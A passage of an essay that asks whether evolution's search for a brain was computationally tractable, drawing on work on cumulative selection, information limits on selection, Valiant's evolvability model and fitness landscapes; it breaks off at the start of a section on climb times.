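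Worms, fish and monkeys all have working brains, but we can't use them as the other sizes because nobody has an agreed measure of n for a brain, or a count of the trials that went into each one. Their brains also didn't come from separate searches. The lineage that led to monkeys started from a fish's brain, so the trials since then went into adding to that brain rather than finding a monkey's brain from nothing. A series of additions would still be better evidence than the human brain alone, if someone could measure how much each one added.

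### What a smaller budget could find

Baum takes the amount of computation evolution used as a warning to anyone who hopes to imitate it. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2008) raises his estimate of the number of creatures from 10³⁵ to 10⁴⁴ and calls direct simulation of evolution "hopeless". The new figure is at least ten thousand times the highest estimate of all the cells that have ever lived, but the increase would let a blind search find only 30 more bits. The physicist Steve Hsu draws the same lesson in his blog post *Eric Baum* (Hsu, 2009). He observes that most forecasts of AI consider the computing needed to simulate a brain but ignore the computing needed to evolve one, and that including it makes the prospects look much worse.

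The warning would be justified for an engineer who used evolution's own method with less computing, though how the search fell short would depend on how the number of trials grows with program length, n. Suppose that evolution needed 10³² trials and the engineer can run a trillionth of that, 10²⁰. If the number of trials grows as n⁴, the engineer can find programs a thousandth as long as evolution's, and every ten-thousandfold increase in computing makes the reachable length ten times greater. If it grows exponentially, the engineer can find programs 62% as long as evolution's, but each tenfold increase in computing adds only about 3% of evolution's length. So an early success with small minds would not show that larger ones were close, and a poor start would not show that the search was intractable.

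The warning does not apply to other methods. If an engineer's method needed n³ trials where evolution's needed n⁴, finding a program of 80 million bits would take 5 × 10²³ trials, 80 million times fewer than evolution's. Cryptographers have seen larger reductions. Aaronson explains that trying every possible divisor of an n-digit number takes about 2ⁿ steps, while the best known method of factoring takes about 2 to the power of the cube root of n.

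Baum also argues that people can't write the program by hand, because finding compact programs is NP-hard. But that hardness isn't enough to make the task hopeless, since evolution faced it too and succeeded. To reduce the search, he proposes that people divide a problem into parts they understand and have a computer search for a program for each part. A blind search for a 120-bit program would have about 10³⁶ candidates. If someone can divide the program into six 20-bit parts and test each separately, there are about six million. Nearly all of the saving depends on knowing where to divide the problem and how to recognise a good part, and evolution had nobody to provide that knowledge.

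Hsu prefers to "cheat" by copying what evolution has already found and emulating the human brain as closely as possible. Copying a design takes work roughly proportional to its length, even if finding it took exponential time. An engineer who succeeded this way would show that a mind can run on a computer, but would learn almost nothing about how hard the first mind was to find.

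## How cumulative selection gathers information

A blind search needs twice as many trials for each additional bit of its target. Selection can need far fewer trials because it keeps partial successes and varies them. The size of the reduction depends on how often a partial improvement helps the animals that carry it.

### Keeping the letters that are right

*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) compares two ways of guessing a secret word of L letters from an alphabet of K letters. In one, the player guesses every letter at random each round and learns only whether the whole word is right, so finding the word takes about Kᴸ rounds. In the other, the player learns after each round which letters are right, keeps those, and guesses the rest again.

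When the player keeps the right letters, each wrong letter has a one in K chance of becoming right in each round, so about L(1 − 1/K)ʳ letters are still wrong after r rounds. This number falls to one after log L / log(K/(K − 1)) rounds, which is roughly K log L (using natural logarithms). Doubling the length of the word adds only about 0.7K rounds, whereas it squares the number of rounds for the player who starts again each time.

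For a word of 20,000 letters from an alphabet of 40, guessing every letter again each round would take about 10 to the power of 32,041 rounds (Wilf and Ewens give the exponent as 34,040, an arithmetical slip). Keeping the correct letters takes about 390 rounds by their main formula, or 414 with a smaller term they omit from the example.

The letters stand for human genes, and a letter becomes correct when a better version of a gene replaces the old one. Each round stands for one year in a population with a million births. Wilf and Ewens estimate that each newborn has about five new mutations in genes or the regions that control them, or 250 per gene per year. If one mutation in 10,000 is an improvement, each gene has a 1 in 40 chance of improving in a given year.

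Taken literally, this means a population could improve every gene in about four centuries. Real populations are much slower, partly because they lose most useful mutations by chance. If only 2% survive, K rises from 40 to 2,000 and the number of rounds rises to about 21,000. Each surviving mutation also needs many generations to spread. Corrections like these still leave the number far below 10 to the power of 32,041.

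### When one letter is useless without another

This game gives far more feedback than natural selection does. After each guess, the player learns whether each of the 20,000 letters is right, whereas selection depends only on how many offspring an animal leaves. The calculation applies to evolution only if each right letter improves reproduction whatever the other letters are.

Suppose instead that letters help only in blocks, and that a block earns nothing until all b of its letters are right. Each block then behaves like a single letter from an alphabet of Kᵇ. For the same word of 20,000 letters, the number of rounds becomes:

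| Letters that must be right together | Rounds needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 414 |
| 2 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 9 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |

The amount of search needed grows exponentially with the size of a block but only logarithmically with the number of blocks. Evolution could therefore accumulate very many improvements to the brain, provided each needed only a few changes at once.

Wilf and Ewens respond to the objection that evolution has not had enough time by showing that the usual calculation behind it is wrong. They don't show how large the blocks are in real genomes.

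### Starting near the target

In Chatterjee and colleagues' basic model, a population's gene changes one DNA letter at a time, and every sequence outside a target region is equally fit, so partial successes bring no advantage. The expected time to find the target region grows exponentially with the length of the gene, even when the region is enormous, such as every sequence that matches some ideal sequence in at least half of its positions.

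Random changes usually lead away from the target. If half the letters match, a mutation hits a wrong letter half the time and then has a one in three chance of correcting it, so it helps with probability 1/6. The other half of the time, it changes a correct letter to a wrong one. Steps away from the target are therefore three times as common as steps towards it. The two are equally common only when a quarter of the letters match, as expected in a random sequence.

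A population that starts one mutation outside the target region has about one chance in three of entering it before drifting far away. Once it has drifted away, it does little better than drawing sequences at random. For a gene of 1,000 letters, only one random sequence in 10⁶⁴ matches the ideal sequence in half its positions.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that several apparent remedies fail. If the starting point is far from the target, even a polynomial number of separate populations would almost certainly miss it in polynomial time. Recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the gene's length, so the search time remains exponential. Even an exponentially growing number of targets, scattered at random through the space of sequences, may not be enough.

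Being able to restart from near the target helps the search. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, and the spare copy can change while the original keeps its function. If the spare is a few mutations from something useful, further mutations will probably take it farther away, but another duplication can produce a fresh copy with the same starting sequence. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a regeneration process and prove that it finds the target in polynomial time, even without selection along the way.

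If a copy needs k particular changes in a gene of L letters, the chance that its next k mutations are exactly those is k!/(3L)ᵏ. For a gene of 1,000 letters, it would take about 4.5 million copies to make two changes this way, 4.5 billion to make three, and 2 × 10¹⁵ to make five. The number of copies is a polynomial in L for any fixed k, but k is in the exponent, as block size is in the guessing game, so the method works only when k is small.

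The theorem about exponential time concerns entirely new functions. If a slope of increasing fitness leads to the target, Chatterjee and colleagues count the foot of the slope as part of the target, so their result is about how long a population takes to reach a slope. Wilf and Ewens calculate how fast a population can climb one. Evolution could have found a brain quickly if its existing genes were usually only a few changes away from the next slope, but nobody has measured how often this was the case.

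### An experiment with and without intermediate rewards

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues compared the two situations directly in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each program is a ring of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. Copying errors alter, insert or delete instructions. Each new program replaces its parent or a neighbour, so a population stays at 3,600.

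The programs needed processing time to copy themselves, and they could earn more of it by performing any of nine logical operations on 32-bit strings. The two easiest operations each doubled a program's processing speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. An output with even one wrong bit earned nothing. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

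Every population began with identical programs that could copy themselves but perform none of the operations. Each had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing. No single mutation could make one perform even the easiest operation. Each run lasted long enough for about 16,000 generations of the original program.

| Operations that earned extra processing time | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- |
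| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

Populations rewarded only for EQU tried more candidates than those rewarded for all nine operations, averaging about 2.2 × 10⁷ each compared with 1.2 × 10⁷. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so both groups tried a negligible fraction of them. The difference was whether selection could preserve intermediate steps toward EQU.

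In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced every ancestor of the most successful program. The EQU operation appeared at the 111th genetic change and needed 35 of the program's 60 instructions. Simpler operations also used 22 of those 35. A single mutation completed EQU because earlier selection had put nearly everything else in place.

Of the 111 changes on the path to EQU, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The change just before EQU destroyed a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed it. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the operation depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Selection can therefore cross a small gap between rewards if the next useful mutation comes before the harmful one dies out.

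EQU evolved by many routes, and no particular simpler operation was essential, since each was missing from at least one of the programs that gave rise to it. Even when one or two of the rewards were missing, 34% of populations still evolved EQU. But the experimenters had chosen operations that share parts, and they gave larger rewards for harder ones. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates of exactly this kind. That answers the charge that they rigged the experiment, but it doesn't show whether the ancestors of humans had similar intermediates. And zero successes in 50 runs without rewards for simpler operations doesn't show that EQU is unreachable that way, because a success rate of a few per cent could easily produce the same result.

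### How much a generation can add

In Wilf and Ewens's example, the word contains about 106,000 bits, so the player gains roughly 260 bits per round. Several biologists have tried to calculate how many bits selection can really add in a generation.

A population gains one bit of information when selection eliminates one of two equally common alternatives. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) gives the example of a species that starts with half its individuals blue-eyed and half brown-eyed, and ends up with only blue eyes. Selection eliminates an alternative when the individuals that carry it die early or have fewer offspring, and a population can sustain only so many of these losses.

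In 1957, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that replacing one version of a gene with another often requires about 30 times as many deaths as there are organisms in a generation. This total hardly depends on how strong selection is, because weaker selection causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations. Haldane suggested an average of one replacement every 300 generations. At that pace, the human lineage has had time for only about 1,000 replacements since it split from chimpanzees.

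Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured the information in a genome by how unlikely the genome was to arise by chance. He showed that selection accumulates information in proportion to the fitness a population loses while replacing its genes. His estimate of that loss gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He concluded that animals had gained about 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

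Worden's 1995 limit is based on the number of offspring. If each pair has N offspring and two survive, selection can add at most log₂(N/2) bits per generation. That is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. Even for a cod with 30 million offspring, the limit is only about 24 bits, and reaching it would require every death to depend on genes rather than luck.

Actual gains should be much smaller. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and evolves in ten stages of four bits, each of which gives its carriers 2% more offspring. One individual in sixteen has the right combination for a stage by chance, and that combination takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The whole organ takes 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. This estimate leaves out the time spent waiting for suitable mutations.

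Worden also applies the idea to language. Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues have proposed that a mental operation called "merge", which combines words into phrases, arose in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. Worden supposes that merge took 24 bits and that there were about 2¹³ people, so the chance that one of them had it was 2⁻¹¹, or about one in 2,000, which Worden considers small enough to reject the theory. But that is the chance in a single generation, and there were about 8,000 generations in 200,000 years, so on these assumptions the event should have happened about four times. A single leap is a blind search, which over that many births can find about 26 bits but not a few hundred.

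### Why sex can raise the limit

Worden wrote in 2022 mainly to answer a 1999 model by the physicist David MacKay. In MacKay's model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, then the less fit half dies. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex and about √G bits with it, which would be 10,000 bits for a genome of 10⁸ positions.

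The gain from selection depends on variation. In a random population, the number of good positions has a standard deviation of √G/2, and removing the worse half raises the average by about 0.4√G. Without sex, the survivors' offspring are nearly copies of their parents, so individuals soon become too similar for selection to raise the average much. Sex restores the variation by mixing genes, so selection can raise the average by a similar amount in the next generation.

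Worden calls the model absurd because the benefits of good genes don't just add up. A chain of chemical reactions needs all its enzymes, so fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. This objection is serious when parts are useless alone, but less so when each part only works a little better or worse, because ranking individuals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

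Worden also argues that under MacKay's model, a 40-bit trait could evolve in one generation, which no plausible process could do. The model doesn't imply this, because with a million positions, one generation of selection raises the share of good variants at each position from 50% to only about 50.04%. The population gains hundreds of good positions in total, but they are spread so thinly that no particular trait changes much. A stronger reason to doubt the model is that it starts with every good variant already common, whereas a real population has to wait for many of them to arise.

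Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derive a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection changes the likely outcomes of evolution from what they would be without it. If selection always produced the same letters at n positions and left the rest to chance, the genome would contain 2n bits. They prove that the information in a population can grow each generation by at most

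k × N × C,

where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies between individuals, and k is 2 if selection acts on both parents of each child and 1 in asexual species.

The limit on information gain depends on population size because selection influences the choice of every parent. A slight bias in one choice adds very little information, but a generation of N individuals involves N or 2N choices. Kimura and Worden ignored chance by treating populations as infinitely large, and their limits are lower by a factor of about N.

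A population can approach the higher limit only if selection on each position is weak. Much of the effect of strong selection is to make a variant spread faster, instead of changing the odds that many other variants spread or die out. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 had 1,000 positions under weak selection. The average position held only 0.088 bits and looked almost random, but the positions together held 88 bits. Weak selection on many positions is not unusual, since traits such as height depend on many genes of small effect.

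### The human lineage and the functional genome

For humans, Hledík and colleagues consider an effective population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, which give a limit of 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. The table applies the limits to the 3 × 10⁵ generations since the split from chimpanzees and the 5 × 10⁸ since the first nervous systems. For simplicity, it uses the human figures throughout.

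| Limit | Bits per generation | Bits since the split | Bits since the first nervous systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimura | 0.29 | 9 × 10⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁸ |
| Worden, for four offspring per pair | 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 2 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹¹ |

Since the split, a blind search could have found only 35 bits, while selection could have gained about 90,000 at Kimura's rate, the lowest in the table. That is enough to specify only about fifteen average-length human genes from scratch, but it is enough for about 45,000 well-chosen single-letter changes to working genes.

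The human genome can hold 6 × 10⁹ bits. Hledík and colleagues cite evidence that less than 15% of it is under detectable selection. At two bits per letter, that part holds at most 9 × 10⁸ bits, and probably fewer because many other sequences would work equally well. At Kimura's rate, selection would have accumulated about a sixth of that maximum since the first nervous systems appeared. Much of the rest could be older, because cells had been evolving for some three billion years before animals appeared. Regions under very weak selection may add more information, but the higher limit applies in those regions.

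Selection must also maintain the information it has gathered, because mutation gradually destroys it. Sexual species under weak selection are not bound by an older limit of about 1/μ positions, where μ is the mutation rate per letter. With 75 single-letter mutations per child, that limit would be 80 million letters, less than 3% of the genome. By Hledík and colleagues' formula for unlinked positions, a population of 10,000 with a C of only 0.01 could maintain more bits than the human genome can hold. Wei Dai had found a similar effect in a simulation reported in the blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, where the amount of information a sexual population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. This might allow the whole genome to be meaningful.

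So evolution does not seem to have been short of capacity to store a brain's design. If selection had gained bits at a steady rate, the number of generations needed would have grown only in proportion to the length of the design, making the search tractable. But the figures in the table are upper limits, and a lineage gains no bits while it waits for several changes that help only in combination.

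### What the genome has to specify

The design of a brain is also much shorter than a description of the finished organ. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) calculates how much information it would take to list every connection in a human brain. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the whole genome can hold.

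The nervous system of the nematode *C. elegans* is so small that listing every synapse would take fewer than 60,000 bits, and its wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. For a large brain, the genome can only contain rules for growing the connections. For example, the single rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours is enough to wire a grid of any size. Zador mentions the long-standing idea that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of a mammal's brain, consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

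Rules in the genome also have to produce some particular abilities without learning, which takes up some of the genome's limited space. Learning then fills in details such as which faces an animal knows. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a spider can build a web and a whale can swim soon after birth. Zador describes deer mice that dig their own species' typical burrow even when raised by mothers of another species.

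Worden estimates that the total design of an animal brain contains at most about 10 million bits, based on 100 million generations at a tenth of a bit each. The paper concludes that at most a few per cent of the human brain's design is new compared with that of other primates. At the same rate, 3 × 10⁵ generations would add 30,000 bits, or 0.3% of the total. The higher limit of Hledík and colleagues would allow far more, so the mathematics alone doesn't prove that the human addition was small. Zador reaches a similar view from anatomy. The basic organisation of the neocortex was in place about 100 million years ago, and there is no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that mouse brains lack.

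Growing a brain from rules may also reduce the number of changes that have to be right at the same time. If a mutation alters a rule that many copies of a circuit share, all the copies change in the same way. Selection can then test a coordinated change to millions of connections in a single step, whereas rewiring the finished brain would require making each change separately.

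## What evolution can learn in polynomial time

Selection gathers information quickly only where small changes keep improving an organism's fitness, and whether they do depends on the task. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning and asks which tasks it can learn when population size and the number of generations grow only polynomially.

### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

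The model starts with n signals, each present or absent. An ideal function f gives the best response, yes or no, to every combination of signals. In a cell, the signals might be the proteins it already contains, and the response might be whether to make one more. The organism's genome encodes some other function, r, and its performance is

Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x),

where x runs over all combinations of signals, D(x) is the share of situations in which combination x occurs, and f(x) and r(x) are +1 for yes and −1 for no. A function that is always right scores 1, one that is right half the time scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

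Each generation then goes through these steps:

1. Mutation produces a limited pool of variants of r.
2. Each variant meets a limited number of situations, and its average score in them serves as an estimate of its performance.
3. If some variants beat r by at least a tolerance t, one of them replaces r. The choice among them is random, but variants that mutation produces more often are more likely to win.
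4. If no variant does that well, the next r comes from those that score no more than t below the old one, which may include the old one itself.

A class of ideal functions is evolvable if, for any chosen error ε, this process can reach a score above 1 − ε for every f in the class, from any starting point, with probability above 1 − ε. The size of the pool, the number of situations, the number of generations and 1/t must each grow no faster than a polynomial in n and 1/ε.

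The limit on t stops selection from acting on exponentially small advantages, which no realistic population could detect. The process has to work from any starting point because a lineage adapting to a new task starts with whatever it evolved for the previous one, and going back to a standard starting point could be fatal.

### A rule that selection can find

Suppose a cell should make a protein only when signals A, B and C are all present, and that each signal is present half the time, independently of the others. Valiant calls this rule a monotone conjunction, because it requires several signals at once and never requires the absence of one. The cell starts with no conditions, so it always makes the protein. A mutation can add a signal to its list of conditions, remove one, or swap one for another. One possible path runs as follows:

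| Signals the cell requires | Situations in which it responds correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.5% |
| D | 50% |
| A, D | 75% |
| A, B, D | 87.5% |
| A, B, C, D | 93.75% |
| A, B, C | 100% |

Every step helps, including adding the irrelevant signal D, because the protein is rarely needed and any added condition makes the cell produce it less often. Once A, B and C are all on the list, dropping D also helps.

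Valiant proves that monotone conjunctions are evolvable when all combinations of signals are equally common. As long as a needed signal is missing, some mutation that adds it gives a detectable improvement, and selection rejects mutations that lose a needed signal. Each step has about n² mutations to try, and the number of generations grows roughly as n log(n/ε). If the right conjunction is very long, the cell needs the protein so rarely that a shorter one is accurate enough.

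In *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, Fidalgo and Ye (2025) ran the model on a computer with up to 50 signals, and monotone conjunctions evolved in one or two generations. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if a random rule includes about half of the 50 signals, they are all present only about once in 33 million situations, and a cell that never makes the protein is almost always right. When rules could also require the absence of signals, success fell to 80% with ten signals and recovered with more. Fidalgo and Ye attribute this pattern to flat regions of the landscape, but their pass mark may also explain it. A cell that never responds scores about 0.94 when the rule has five signals, just under the 0.95 needed to pass, and with longer rules it passes without having learned anything.

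### A rule that selection cannot find

Now suppose the cell should make the protein only when an odd number of A, B and C are present. This is a parity function. A cell that ignores C is right exactly half the time, however it responds to A and B, because C is present half the time and its presence reverses the right answer. A cell that ignores all three signals is also right half the time, so a cell that has found two of them has no advantage over one that has found none.

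If cells can compute only parity functions, every wrong list of signals scores 0 and the right one scores 1. Selection can't favor one wrong list over another, so evolution has to search blindly through the 2ⁿ possible lists of n signals. Allowing other kinds of rule helps little, because the squares of a rule's correlations with all 2ⁿ parity functions add up to at most 1. A rule can therefore score 0.01 or more against at most 10,000 of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the number of tests at roughly 2ⁿt², where t is the tolerance. With 100 signals and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 10²⁶ tests. With 200 signals, it is about 10⁵⁶, far more than the number of cells that have ever lived.

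The same task is easy for a learner that can look at examples one at a time. Each example gives an equation, because it shows which signals were present and whether an odd number of the relevant ones were. With 100 signals, solving the equations usually takes slightly more than 100 random examples and about a million steps. If some of the answers are wrong at random, however, parity becomes a standard example of a problem that is hard to learn. Evolution has no access to the equations because an organism's successes and failures all go into one total, its number of offspring.

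In Fidalgo and Ye's simulations, parity evolved with five signals, for which there are only 32 lists, but did not evolve with ten or more. Valiant concedes that parity may look biologically unnatural, but says the theory predicts this, since organisms can't depend on functions that can't evolve. The absence of large parity functions in nature is only weak support for the theory, though, because organisms may have no use for them.

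### Learning from correlations

Two models of learning from computer science help show evolution's limits. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner receives random examples labeled with the right answers. It must find, in polynomial time and with high probability, a rule that is right in nearly all situations. In Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, the learner can only ask for averages over examples, not see individual ones. It can ask, for instance, how often the right answer is yes when signal A is present, and each reply may be off by up to a small tolerance.

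A correlational query is even more limited. The learner proposes a rule and learns roughly how well its answers match the right ones, which is what Valiant's performance score measures. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (Feldman, 2011) describes Feldman's 2008 proof that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when a learner can master it in polynomial time from correlational queries alone. Evolution in Valiant's model is therefore as powerful as this kind of learner, apart from polynomial factors. But the equivalence allows any encoding of functions and any efficiently computable mutations, and in the general proof Feldman chooses both to suit the learning method. The proof doesn't show that mutations in DNA would work as well.

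The restriction to correlations matters most when the mix of situations can vary. Any statistical query can be split into a correlational query and a question about the situations alone, such as how often A and B occur together. Correlations don't answer that second question when the mix is unknown. But if the mix is fixed, the answer can be built into the mutations in advance, and evolution can then learn anything learnable from statistical queries.

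This difference explains a disagreement about weak evolvability, which means reliably doing slightly better than chance. In ordinary learning, anyone who can do slightly better than chance on every mix of situations can also get as close to perfect as desired. Boosting does this by concentrating on the situations that earlier rules got wrong. Yu and Zhou (2009) claimed in *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* that the same is true of evolution, and that conjunctions can therefore evolve under every mix of situations. Feldman proved instead that conjunctions are weakly evolvable under every mix, but that evolution can't always make them accurate.

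His proof makes some situations more common and others rarer, by at most a factor of three. With the right adjustment, no group of up to a third of the relevant signals has any correlation with the right answer, so a partly correct list again brings no advantage. The remaining errors are confined to rare situations, because a cell that needs many signals at once seldom has to respond. A mistake made once in a thousand situations does little harm if the situation is an ordinary meal, but a great deal if it is an attack by a predator.

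### When responses come in degrees

Much of this difficulty disappears if organisms can respond by degrees, as a cell does when it makes a moderate amount of a protein. Feldman considers a case in which a response halfway between right and wrong is penalized a quarter as much as a wrong one. Evolution can then find linear threshold functions under every mix of situations. Such a function gives each signal a weight, adds up the weights of the signals present, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold, much like the simplest models of a neuron. Conjunctions and majority votes are both of this kind. Each mutation needs to make only a small change to the influence of one signal. Until performance is nearly perfect, some such change always gives a detectable improvement. The proof requires only that the totals not fall too close to the threshold.

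Valiant had earlier shown that if every weight must be 0 or 1, in the genome as well as in the ideal function, these functions are not evolvable unless NP = RP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. Feldman's theorem covers the same ideal functions but lets the organism use fractional weights and graded responses, and the search becomes tractable. Rich and colleagues' hardness proofs, like Valiant's theorem, limit what evolution may produce, in this case to fixed kinds of mind. A larger range of candidates, with finer differences between them, might therefore be easier to search.

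In some cases, irrelevant signals don't slow evolution down. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* (2013) gives mechanisms for evolving functions that depend on only a few signals, in a number of generations that doesn't grow with the total number available. Sex can also reduce the number of generations needed. In *Evolution with Recombination* (2011), Varun Kanade added recombination to Valiant's model and proved that conjunctions and threshold functions can, under some mixes of situations, evolve in exponentially fewer generations than earlier proofs had required. This takes a larger population, which suits insects better than human ancestors, whose populations were small.

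### From evolvable to learnable

Everything evolvable in this sense is also learnable. Valiant proves this by showing that a learner with random examples can imitate evolution. The learner lists the variants of its current rule, scores them on the examples, applies the same selection rule, and repeats. Each step takes polynomial time, and so does the whole process.

A learner that can use more than total scores can always do at least as well as this imitation, and sometimes far better. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) describes functions of d variables for which a learner restricted to correlations needs about d to the power of p/2 examples, where p depends on the function, while a learner with unrestricted statistical queries needs only about d. With 1,000 variables and p = 6, that is a billion examples compared with a thousand, ignoring constant factors. Gradient descent, the standard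 way of training neural networks, isn't confined to correlations. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows that a second training step on the same examples can extract information that correlations would miss.

If human-level brains belong to an evolvable class, a learner with the same feedback as evolution can find one in polynomial time. Anyone who believes that finding a mind is intractable for every searcher, even in the environments our ancestors lived in, must therefore deny that brains belong to such a class. Some learnable classes, such as parity, are not evolvable, so showing that machines can learn something would not show that selection could have found it.

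*Universal Imitation Games* (2024) says that Valiant's model makes "many possibly ad-hoc assumptions" about evolution, and that treating everything evolvable as learnable might seem too limiting. Valiant accepts that real evolution may be more powerful than his model, but conjectures that a PAC learner could still match it. This is plausible, because the imitation argument would still hold with sex, changing population sizes and other complications, provided that a computer could simulate them in polynomial time and had the same feedback.

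### Whether brains belong to an evolvable class

Nobody has shown that they do, and it is unclear which class to test. A class that contains only the human brain is trivially evolvable, because an evolutionary process could start with the answer built in. A class that contains every function a network of neurons could compute might be so broad that learning it would mean solving problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. A useful answer needs a class between these two, defined without reference to what evolution produced.

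Membership would not make the search feasible either, since the polynomial may be large. For monotone conjunctions, Valiant's proof uses about (n/ε)⁶ situations to test each variant. With 100 signals (n) and an error (ε) of 0.1, that is 10¹⁸ situations per variant, and each generation has about 10,000 variants. If each animal met a million relevant situations in its life, a generation would need 10¹⁶ animals, ten times the earlier rough estimate for all vertebrates alive at once. With a million signals, about the number of fibres in a human optic nerve, testing each variant would take 10⁴² situations.

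The proof allows for these figures, but evolution need not match them. Valiant chose a large sample to make errors extremely unlikely, but with 100 signals, a few times 10¹⁴ situations per variant would already keep the chance of an error below one in a trillion per test. The tolerance is harder to reduce. Some of the improvements the proof relies on are only about one part in a million, far too small to outweigh drift in a population as small as the human lineage's. So a class can be evolvable in general even if selection in the human lineage was too weak to follow the path the proof describes.

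### Building a function in stages

A lineage can also reach functions outside every evolvable class through a series of easier targets, which Valiant calls evolvable target pursuit. Simple functions evolve first because they are useful in themselves. Their outputs then serve as new signals for the next layer of functions, and so on without limit.

Parity is much easier to evolve if each intermediate step is useful. Suppose a cell already benefits from detecting whether exactly one of two signals, A and B, is present. This is a parity function of two signals, like EQU in Lenski and colleagues' experiment, and with 100 signals there are only 4,950 pairs to try. The cell can then combine the output with a third signal, C. If every such addition is useful, 99 small searches produce a parity function of 100 signals, which would take about 10²⁶ tests to find as a single target.

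This weakens the inference from evolution to learning. A learner that receives the same intermediate targets can imitate each stage, but one that receives only examples of the final behaviour may face a problem that evolution never had to solve. Luck could also have played a part, since according to Valiant each target becomes evolvable through a "serendipitous combination" of the environment and what earlier stages produced. The theory can show that a given stage is tractable, but not how often environments supply a series of stages that leads to a brain. That frequency depends on the shape of real fitness landscapes.

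Valiant also argues that if only limited classes of functions are evolvable, evolved systems should consist of many small parts with separate roles. The division of brains into areas and cell types fits this, but it could have other causes, such as the need to keep connections between neurons short.

### Evolving a learner

If evolution only had to find a brain that learns, then only the learning mechanism had to be evolvable. Such a brain can learn functions that selection could not have found. An animal experiences situations one at a time and can remember what followed from each. This kind of information makes parity easy to learn, but evolution discards it.

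Valiant suggests viewing an organism's knowledge and skills as the sum of what its ancestors learned over billions of years and what it has learned since conception. *The Parameters of Educability* (Valiant, 2024) proposes that humans, unlike other living species, inherit a combination of three abilities: learning from experience, learning from instruction, and chaining together knowledge acquired at different times. Each ability's mathematical definition requires it to run in polynomial time, so a brain with all three would be fast enough to use.

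How hard it was for evolution to find such a brain is a separate question. Learning from experience is widespread among animals and useful even in crude forms, so selection could have improved it gradually. Learning from instruction helps only when others have something to teach, and it is risky because, as Valiant points out, an educable creature has little ability to check what others tell it. He leaves open how the three abilities came together in human evolution.

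## Fitness landscapes that help or block the search

Valiant's theory can't show how often small changes to a real organism lead to further improvements. That depends largely on how genes affect one another. If a good mutation stayed good whatever else the genome contained, selection could improve the genes in any order. In practice, a mutation's value often depends on which other variants its carrier has, a dependence biologists call epistasis.

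### Genes that change each other's value

Suppose one gene has variants a and A, another has b and B, and AB is the fittest combination. The table gives relative numbers of offspring in three cases.

| Genotype | A and B independent | A needs B | Each needs the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ab | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ab | 102 | 98 | 98 |
| aB | 103 | 103 | 99 |
| AB | 105 | 105 | 105 |

If the genes are independent, selection can add A and B in either order. If A needs B, selection must add B first. If each needs the other, a population of ab organisms sits on a local peak, and a valley of lower fitness separates it from AB.

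A landscape with more than one peak is rugged. Every rugged landscape contains some pairs of genes that depend on each other in this way, but such a pair doesn't always trap a population. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) gives an example in which a third gene lets the population avoid the trap. The lineage first acquires a variant C, reaches ABC by uphill steps, and then loses C, leaving AB.

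The standard model of ruggedness is the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and others developed in the 1980s. It has N genes with two variants each. Fitness is the sum of the genes' contributions, and each gene's contribution depends on its own variant and the variants of K other genes. When K is 0, there is one peak, and any uphill path reaches it in at most N steps. When K is N − 1 and the contributions are random, neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitnesses. The probability that a genotype is fitter than all N of its neighbours is then 1/(N + 1), so a landscape of 100 genes has about 10²⁸ peaks.

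### How long a climb can take

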